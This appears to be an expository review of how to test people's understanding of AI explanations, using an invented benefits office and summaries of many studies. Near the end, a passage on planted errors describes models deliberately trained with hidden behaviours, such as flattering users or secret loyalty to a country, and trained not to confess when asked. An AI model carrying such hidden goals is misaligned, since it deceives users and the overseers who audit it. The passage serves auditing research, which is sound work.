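In the main experiment, 340 people each made 40 predictions, half with the explanation on screen and half from memory, and then tried to change 40 cases. With the flowchart in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases. From memory, they correctly predicted 63.9% of each. The flowchart agreed with the AI in 90% of cases, so someone who followed it without a mistake would have scored 90%. People probably earned much of their score with the flowchart in view by reading it rather than by knowing the AI.

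People shown weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation on screen. For wine, they did better from memory than people shown a flowchart, 72.3% to 63.9%. For mushrooms, whose attributes combine less regularly, the flowchart group did better with the explanation on screen, 78.7% to 65.6%, so neither format is better in general. A benefit rule with sharp limits is more like a flowchart, and claimants may find a flowchart easy to follow on screen but hard to remember.

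Changing a case to flip the AI's output was harder. In the wine task, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with rules 26.8%. To estimate who used which strategy, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of human memory and reasoning to the answers. According to the model, people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of cases, which was quick but the least accurate strategy. The researchers did not observe these strategies directly. They had excluded 300 people who failed a basic check on the interface and the explanations, so results for the general public would probably be worse.

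### Right answers without the rule, and the reverse

A good prediction score is weaker evidence of understanding if people could have got it by following a surface cue. When the participants in Rawshan and colleagues' *CoAX* study saw coloured bars for and against each output, they judged which colour there was more of. This works well and doesn't require knowing what the attributes mean. A few people who saw bars without a direction ignored the attributes' values and learned patterns in the bars, such as one attribute's bar being longer than another's. Of the 23 people in the line-chart experiment who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 9 described the wrong pattern and 2 reported none. Some of these 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words.

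A claimant could also pick up a surface cue. If every frozen household in her training cases had someone starting a new job, she might conclude that new jobs cause freezes. She would do well on any test where new jobs and freezes still went together. To catch this mistake, the researchers need cases that separate a new job from a rise in income, such as a new job at the same pay and an old job with a large bonus.

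People can also know the rule and still score poorly. One student in *Rules or Weights?* knew that the sign of the total decided the answer, but said that when the total was close to zero, "the exact math involved is too complicated for me." Others remembered the flowchart but not the right cut-off. In the line-chart experiment, 17 people named the rule when 85% of the explanations were correct, but 9 of them scored below 80%, perhaps because the band sometimes marked the wrong bump.

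The mother in the benefits example might know that a 20% change freezes her file. If her income rises from 1,600 to 1,950, she may divide the 350 increase by the new figure, get 18%, and expect to be paid. The office divides by the old figure, gets 22%, and freezes the file. Researchers could distinguish errors in calculation from ignorance of the rule by asking people to state the rule as well as predict, and by giving some of them a calculator. Even correct arithmetic may not be enough, as people in an experiment on school-choice rules could compute the outcomes but missed what they implied.

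## Can people say what would have happened if the facts had been different?

A what-if question starts from a case whose result people already know, whereas forward prediction starts from a new case. Suppose the invented benefits office pays a mother of two who has a steady income of 2,050 and savings of 4,000. Would it still pay her if her income were 2,200? It would not, because the limit for two children is 2,100. If she also had a third child, the office would pay her at that income, because her limit would be 2,400.

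A neighbour who knows only that "poorer families get paid" could do well on a prediction test if most of the families were either very poor or comfortably off. He would probably get the what-if questions wrong, because he knows that a higher income makes payment less likely but not whether another 150 is enough to stop it. He also has no reason to expect a third child to restart the payments, since the child doesn't lower the mother's income.

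A person who knows the first result can take a shortcut and simply repeat it. Researchers therefore need some changes that alter the result and some that don't, for the same reason that they balance the cases in a prediction test. They can also ask several questions about the same family and give credit only if all the answers are right. If each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses will get three in a row right one time in eight.

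These questions seem harder than plain predictions. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people were slower and less accurate at saying whether a changed input would change a system's recommendation than at predicting the recommendation itself.

### Giving people the answer

A counterfactual explanation gives people a change that would have changed the result, for example, "If your income had been 2,050 instead of 2,200, we would have paid you." It answers one what-if question, chosen by the explainer. The mother can repeat it, but she doesn't know where between 2,050 and 2,200 the limit is, or that a third child would have raised it. To find out how much she has learned, researchers have to ask her about changes the explanation didn't mention.

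Many studies of counterfactual explanations don't test whether people can say what would have happened if the facts had been different. Warren and colleagues gave people counterfactual explanations but tested them with forward prediction. Their 127 participants learned to predict an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on the number of units, the time spent drinking, body weight, gender and whether the person had eaten. In each of 40 practice cases, participants guessed and then saw the app's answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The third group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases, half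 of them over the limit, without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions, practice and test | Total satisfaction score | Total trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw only results, though by less than five percentage points. The causal group scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. But it reported the least satisfaction and trust, and was clearly below the counterfactual group on both. A designer who looked only at these ratings might conclude that causal explanations were worse than no explanation, even though they did not harm people's predictions and may have helped a little.

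Practice made people better at judging the effect of gender and of a full stomach, but not of units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, because accuracy was lower for facts that varied more. Claimants might likewise find it easier to learn how an extra child affects their claim than where the income limit is.

An explainer can also give a range instead of a single alternative, such as "We would have paid you at any steady income below 2,100." *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI. Some participants saw a single altered house (a point counterfactual), others saw ranges of values (an interval counterfactual) or scores for the importance of each feature, and the rest got no explanation.

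When participants could see the AI's prediction, only the interval group estimated the true price significantly better than people without explanations. The advantage for the point counterfactual group was not quite significant (p = .08), and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so it is too early to say that ranges are better than points. In the next task, participants had to say what the AI would predict for new houses, and no group did better than any other.

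Röber and colleagues count the better price estimates as a gain in understanding, which seems generous. The interval group also let the AI decide more often in a later task, and people generally made bigger errors when they relied on their own judgment. The group may have estimated prices better by staying closer to the AI's prediction, without understanding any better how the AI worked.

### What European law requires

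Organisations in the European Union have a legal reason to consider counterfactual explanations. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A benefits office presumably could not meet this duty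 by publishing its source code.

The court did not require counterfactual explanations, but a national court may accept them as one way to comply. It wrote that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes this as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

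The right is mainly meant to let people give their views on an automated decision and contest it. Whether an explanation achieves this is partly an empirical question, and what-if questions are a good way to investigate it. The sentence about an income of 2,050 might satisfy a court and still leave the mother unable to tell whether a third child would have changed the decision.

### Language models that explain themselves

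If the automated system is a language model, people can ask it to explain its own answers. Researchers judge these explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they let someone predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model does give that answer, the explanation helped the reader predict it, even though the explanation is false.

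Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. A model answered a question and explained its answer, and a language model then wrote related questions. People used the explanation to infer how the first model would answer each related question, or marked that the explanation didn't imply an answer. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but it also answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

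On yes/no questions, the answers people inferred from the explanations matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. The match was no better for explanations that people found more plausible. However, Chen, Zhong and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so people might have predicted some of them correctly anyway.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered versions of questions it had already answered, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

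Results also depended on how the question changed. When the new version added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it changed a premise, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, people scored 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than guessing. Some wrote that the explanation did not cover the condition that had changed. Others had answered correctly until a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

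Language models that took the same kind of test seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to answer, whereas people had to guess, which probably explains part of the difference. On the questions that people answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

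*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a larger comparison that the same two researchers published in June, used only AI judges. The main judge predicted how three small language models would answer 1,204 questions. Before each prediction, it saw the model's answer to a different question about the same passage, either alone or with one of several explanations.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
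|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential text, reworded fluently by an AI | about 2 |
| The most influential word | about 0 |

In the fourth row, the fluent version was much less useful than the plain sentence, which is a warning for anyone who uses a chatbot to make technical explanations more readable. The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. One model's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points when the judge predicted that model, and by 18 points on average when it predicted the other two, so most of what the judge learned must have been about the passage rather than the particular model. The second question also did not change any facts, so the task was closer to forward prediction than to a what-if test.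 Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used questions much more like those about the mother of two. Eighteen language models made judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained them. Five other AI systems then predicted what each model would decide about a person who differed in at most two facts. Seeing the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. That was 11% to 37% of the gap between accuracy without the explanations and perfect accuracy.

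However, between 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation was the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who relied on the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

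Mayne and colleagues also replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the share of the possible improvement that was achieved fell only from 36% to 32%. A model's knowledge of itself seems to help a little, but most of the benefit comes from a sensible explanation of the case, which another model can provide.

Mayne and colleagues' method of choosing the changes would also work well for tests with people. They took both versions of each case from real data so that the altered facts made sense together, and kept the versions similar because a very different case would test what else the predictor knows. In the benefits office example, a realistic change would be for the mother to have a third child and cut her working hours, so that her income falls from 2,050 to 1,600. A third child and a lower income both seem to favour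 payment, but the office freezes her file because her income has dropped by about 22%.

### Simulated test-takers

Programs other than language models can also simulate test-takers. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained a program on the cases and explanations that participants in an experiment would see, then tested it on new ones. One task was to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. They also gave this task to 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of explanation, who practised on 15 cases before answering 15 more.

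| Explanation | Simulated test-taker after 16 practice cases | People after 15 practice cases |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

All three kinds of explanation gave people a score for each feature, but only LIME's scores helped. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. A high SHAP score means that the feature raised this output, but increasing the feature might not raise it further. The simulation correctly identified LIME as the useful explanation but greatly overestimated how well people would do with it. Many workers learned to use the LIME scores, but others never did. Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend their simulations to "inform, not replace" experiments with people.

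Language models may be better stand-ins for some purposes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Different tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the 60% match in the January study. Chen, Zhong and colleagues trained people to infer only what followed from the text, whereas the January volunteers could use hunches, and many assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer.

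A simulated test-taker is therefore useful for finding and discarding explanations that lack the necessary information, but it is a poor guide to how many people will find and use that information when it is there. Even if a language model can work out the income limit from the office's letter, the office still has to check whether claimants can.

### Questions that the explanation does not settle

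People can't answer some what-if questions from what they have read. Suppose the office writes to the mother, "We refused your claim because your income of 2,200 is above the limit of 2,100 for two children." She can't tell from this whether the office would have paid her if her income had been 2,050 and her savings 12,000, because the letter doesn't mention savings. If she answers "yes", she has read too much into the letter, and she is also wrong, because the office would still have refused her claim.

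Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each kind, participants judged one statement that could be judged true or false from the explanation and one that could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model showed which feature mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

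On the settled statements, 85% of people were right with a chart of how two features together changed the prediction, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual explanation, and 50% with the full model, shown as a formula or a tree. On the unsettled statements, people did worse with every kind of explanation. Their best result was 39%, with counterfactual explanations, compared with 33% for guessing. The two charts were the easiest to understand, but people who saw them were less likely to recognise an unsettled statement than people who saw a counterfactual. People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to these statements were more confident than those who correctly answered that they couldn't tell.

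Some participants may have relied on the common knowledge that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes. A person who finds an explanation baffling may also choose "cannot infer" every time, which would improve her score on the unsettled statements without improving her understanding. This could explain part of the advantage of counterfactual explanations.

A good test should therefore mix questions whose correct answer is "cannot be known" with answerable ones, and compare how often people choose "cannot be known" for each. The question also has to name the source, for example "from this letter alone", because a claimant who already knows the savings limit would be right to answer that the office would refuse. Recognising the gap is also useful in practice, since a mother who realises that the letter doesn't cover savings can ask the office about them before she puts an inheritance in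 the bank.

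## Can people tell when the system, or its explainer, is wrong?

Suppose the invented benefits office writes to a mother of two who has a steady income of 2,000 and savings of 3,000: "We have refused your claim because your income is over the limit of 2,100." The refusal is wrong because her income is 100 below the limit, her savings are below 10,000, and nothing has happened that would freeze her file. An error detection test would show her this letter among others, some of them correct, and ask which she would dispute.

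Forward prediction doesn't test whether people can tell when the system is wrong. Someone who has noticed that the software refuses families like hers could predict the refusal and still think it was right. To dispute it, she has to compare what the office did with what its rules require. Researchers also need a standard outside the system, such as the published rules, because rerunning the case through the software would only repeat the mistake.

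### Why overall accuracy hides the answer

Suppose claimants check their letters with a chatbot that judges 80% of letters correctly. A claimant who always agrees with it is right 80% of the time but never notices its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report people's accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

A chatbot can raise people's overall accuracy while making them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. For example, claimants working alone might score 60% both on cases the chatbot gets right and on cases it gets wrong. With the chatbot, which is right in 80% of cases, they might score 95% where it is right and 20% where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, but their accuracy where the chatbot is wrong would fall by two-thirds.

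Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern in October. They had 416 online raters judge 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations in which an AI might be lying, and robot plans that might be dangerous. Three raters voted on each item. Some raters had no help, some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale, and some worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had written and mostly answered.

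| AI help | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Help barely changed raters' overall accuracy, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Raters without help recognised unsafe robot plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given smaller questions. Raters with help were better at recognising safe plans, but a supervisor would probably not choose to miss more unsafe plans in exchange.

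When Sonnet's top candidate answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. Listing several candidates is supposed to remind people that the top one may be wrong. The candidates appeared in random order, so the raters weren't just taking the first.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They studied each kind of help separately and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. "Wrong" also refers to the answer the AI gave when working alone, which was not always the advice a rater saw. Still, a weaker group should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong. These groups did worse where it was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect of people who were relying on it.

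### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Accuracy on the AI's mistakes can mislead too, since a claimant who disputes every letter will catch every wrong one. Psychologists have a way of dealing with this called signal detection theory, which they use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. In the letter test, a hit is disputing a wrong letter and a false alarm is disputing a correct one. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two standard formulas:

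d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The person's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well she tells wrong letters from correct ones. It is 0 if she disputes the same percentage of each. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she wants before she disputes a letter. It is positive if she is reluctant to dispute letters and negative if she is quick to.

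Imagine three claimants who each judge 50 wrong letters and 50 correct ones:

| Claimant | Hits | False alarms | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 15 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 63% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Suspicious | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 63% | 1.23 | −1.14 |
| Well informed | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

The trusting and suspicious claimants are equally accurate and equally sensitive (they have the same d′), but the trusting one gives up money the office owes her and the suspicious one files 35 hopeless appeals. An explainer that improves people's understanding of the rules should raise d′, while a warning that the office makes mistakes might change only c, which measures how readily people call a decision wrong.

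Benk and Miller found that AI advice can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a group with a particular theme, and some of them had advice from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. People who received advice were more willing to say that the theme was there than people without AI, especially if the advice came with explanations (c was lower by 0.34). Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. However, a hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme, not catching a mistake by the AI, so the result doesn't show that people became worse at checking the AI's work.

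Counting only the errors that overseers catch can be badly misleading, as an experiment with AI overseers shows. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see a review that revealed the problem, and they caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the good ones, and this rose to 96% as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how an AI had supposedly checked them.

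Chen, Zheng and colleagues also recorded whether the overseer named the requirement the restaurant broke, which they call a right-reason hit. This would also be useful in tests with people. It would distinguish a mother who shows some understanding by disputing her letter because 2,000 is less than 2,100 from one who disputes it because the office refuses everyone and is right only by luck.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

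Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what helps people notice a chatbot's mistakes. Each of 308 American adults answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time, though nobody told them this. The response might include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, but didn't necessarily describe how the chatbot arrived at it.

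| Theta's response | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | d′, from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong, and made them more confident. Sources helped in both cases. The negative values of d′ mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so people's intuitions tended to favor wrong answers. Scores would presumably be higher on easier questions, but even with sources people could hardly tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.

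These figures also show how much overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta right half the time, people averaged 52.6% with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have averaged about 69% with sources and about 72% with explanations. A benefits office with a fairly reliable chatbot could conclude from overall accuracy that explanations work better than sources, even though claimants given explanations would catch fewer of the chatbot's mistakes.

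Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Even with a contradiction, they still went along with the wrong answer about 70% of the time. The mother's refusal letter doesn't contradict itself, because it gives the income limit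 but not her income. To notice the mistake, she has to compare the limit with what she earns.

Explanations can help people catch an AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while people who also saw an explanation by a language model corrected 47.5%. Those who saw the explanation also agreed with more of the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%). Participants rated these explanations the most favourably, so in this case they preferred explanations that did help them.

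The difference may be that people can check an argument about an LSAT question using only the question itself, but they can't work out the population of Brazil by reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) fits this account. Participants could not verify the AI's answers, and both its reasoning and its after-the-fact explanations made them accept more answers, right or wrong. Only a "dual explanation", which presumably argues both for and against the answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. If this account is correct, a chatbot that explains why a claim was refused should show the claimant's own figures next to the published limit, so she can compare them herself.

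### When a clear model hides a mistake

People can also become better at predicting a system and worse at noticing its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices, but some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment. As expected, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's prices.

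The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who had seen a formula stayed closer to this price than people who had not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups moved about equally far from the model's price, but the people who had seen a formula were further from the actual sale price.

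Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another, people estimated the prices before seeing the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. A claimant who is busy working out her income limit may similarly fail to notice that the office has counted only one of her children. Writing down what she expects to receive before she opens the letter might help.

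### Errors of the system and errors of the explainer

The mother's refusal could have come about in several ways. Perhaps the software counted one child, applied the limit of 1,800, and refused her. The program that writes the letters might then have looked up the limit for two children and printed that. In that case, the office has made one error in the decision and another in the explanation. Either can happen without the other:

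| | Explanation matches what the software did | Explanation doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Her savings are 12,000, and the chatbot tells her they are too high | Her savings are 12,000, and the chatbot blames her income |
| Wrong refusal | The software counted one child, and the chatbot tells her so | The software counted one child, and the chatbot tells her that 2,000 is too much for a family with two |

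*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that explain themselves. A model can give a wrong answer and describe its reasons faithfully, or give a convincing explanation that has little to do with what influenced its answer. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision is very useful. The mother knows how many children she has, so if the explanation shows that the system used the wrong number, she can see at once what to appeal against.

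A test can easily miss a wrong explanation of a correct refusal. Suppose the chatbot tells an applicant that her income is too high when the real reason is her savings. She is right not to dispute the refusal, so she gets full marks, but she may then cut her working hours to lower her income and be refused again. When a refusal is wrong, she may know that she is entitled to the money but believe the chatbot's incorrect account of why she didn't get it, and so appeal on the wrong grounds. Researchers therefore need to ask her, for each case, whether the decision was right and whether the explanation gives the real reason for it.

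Knowing the rules isn't enough to tell why the software made a particular decision. A household with an income of 2,300 and savings of 12,000 breaks both limits, and the software may have stopped at whichever it checked first. To find out which limit that was, a claimant would need the office's records or a way to submit altered cases. The experiments by Shi and Kim and their colleagues measured only whether people reached the right answer, so they offer little evidence on whether people notice when an explanation misstates how a system works.

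Wrong explanations can harm people's performance even after they stop using the AI. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Wrong explanations made them worse at the task, both with the AI and alone afterwards.

### Planting the errors

At a real benefits office, nobody knows how many wrong letters have gone unnoticed, so the hit rate can't be calculated. Researchers can get around this with seeded errors, mistakes they plant themselves so that they know the right answer.

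Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted flaws in image classifiers. They added a mark, such as a hospital's tag, to all the training images in one category, so the classifier relied on the mark instead of the bone or dog in the image. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier that was either flawed or normal.

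In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw only a flawed classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3, so people hesitated but did not reject it. Even among participants warned about the possible flaws, only one kind of explanation led people to reject a flawed classifier, with a median of 2. That kind measures how much the classifier relies on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, so someone has to suspect that concept first. In separate checks without participants, methods that highlight parts of an image also tended to highlight a hospital tag that the classifier was ignoring. This explainer error would cause false alarms.

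Later exercises have planted flaws in language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and three of the four teams searching for it succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess when asked. The auditor was an AI agent rather than a person, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time just by chatting with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool.

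Some tools that found good evidence when tested alone didn't help the agent. It used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant. People may well have the same trouble with a chatbot's explanations. However, the scores don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model, because all 56 models had something to find and wrong guesses weren't penalized. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by including normal classifiers.

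The choice of errors to plant also affects the score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI tools review them. The best tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. The seven that no tool caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's data analysis and had 20 people review it. Reviewers could find five by reading what the AI had written, but had to check its claims against the evidence to find the other three.

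A test for the benefits office should include all of these. The researchers could have a chatbot state the wrong limit, misreport a family's savings in a way people can detect only by checking the bank statement, or explain the income rule correctly but leave out the freeze. They should also include plenty of error-free letters and explanations, and ask people to name each error they report. The omitted freeze is likely to be the hardest to catch because every sentence the claimant reads will be true.

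## Can people step in and get the outcome they want?

A claimant who spots a mistake in her letter still has to get the office to correct it. If the office has followed its rules exactly, she needs to find out what she can do to get a different result. An intervention test measures whether people can get the outcome they want in cases like these. Researchers set a goal, decide which actions people may take and how long they have, and score the result.

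Suppose a worker with two children and savings of 4,000 reports an income of 1,600 to the invented benefits office one month and 2,000 the next. Both figures are below her limit of 2,100, but the rise is 25%, so the office freezes her file. To turn this into a test, researchers could build a copy of the office's website and add a rule that the office releases a file once it has payslips for both months. People playing the worker could send reports, correct old ones, upload documents or appeal. They would have 20 minutes, during which 30 simulated days would pass. The simplest score would be whether the file is open at the end, but researchers could also count the days without payment and the actions that achieved nothing.

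The instructions have to say that reports must be true. Otherwise, someone might falsely "correct" the second report to 1,900 to bring the rise below 20%. She would show that she understands the rule well, but she would also be lying to a public office.

Getting her file released once may only show that she found the upload button. A second task could be to avoid another freeze when her overtime ends. If her income fell back from 2,000 to 1,600, the drop would be exactly 20% and the office would keep paying. At 1,550 the office would freeze the file again, so she would need to ask her employer for a few more hours.

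The permitted actions depend on who is taking the test. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes three levels of intervention. A person can switch the automation off for a while, take over in small steps (as a driver does when she finishes parking a car herself), or temporarily change the data or thresholds the automation uses. A caseworker might be able to suspend the 20% check for one household, but a claimant can only submit the reports and documents that the office accepts.

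### The sugar factory

People can learn to control a system without being able to answer questions about it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. In each round they chose how many workers to hire and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. The goal was 9,000 tons. Nobody told them the equation:

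new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and both run from 1 to 12. In about two rounds out of three, the computer also moves the output up or down by one unit at random.

The factory's equation is simple, but its output behaves oddly. If the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, it produces 12,000. If she keeps the same 900 workers, output falls back to 6,000. She would have done better to hire 700 or 800 at the start, because anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counted as on target.

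Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it, such as what the factory would produce if output was 6,000 tons and the workforce rose from 600 to 900. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Across ten sets of results, the correlation between control and correct answers averaged −0.31, so people who controlled the system better tended to give slightly worse answers. Many psychologists took this as evidence of two kinds of learning, one that people can put into words and one they can't.

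Berry later co-wrote a critique of this interpretation. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) argued that good controllers spend most of their time near the target, so they see only a few of the possible combinations of workers and output. The questions covered all the combinations. In an experiment with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations in the second block of 30 rounds were on target less often (r = −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (r = 0.37). Control and correct answers were not significantly correlated (r = −0.10).

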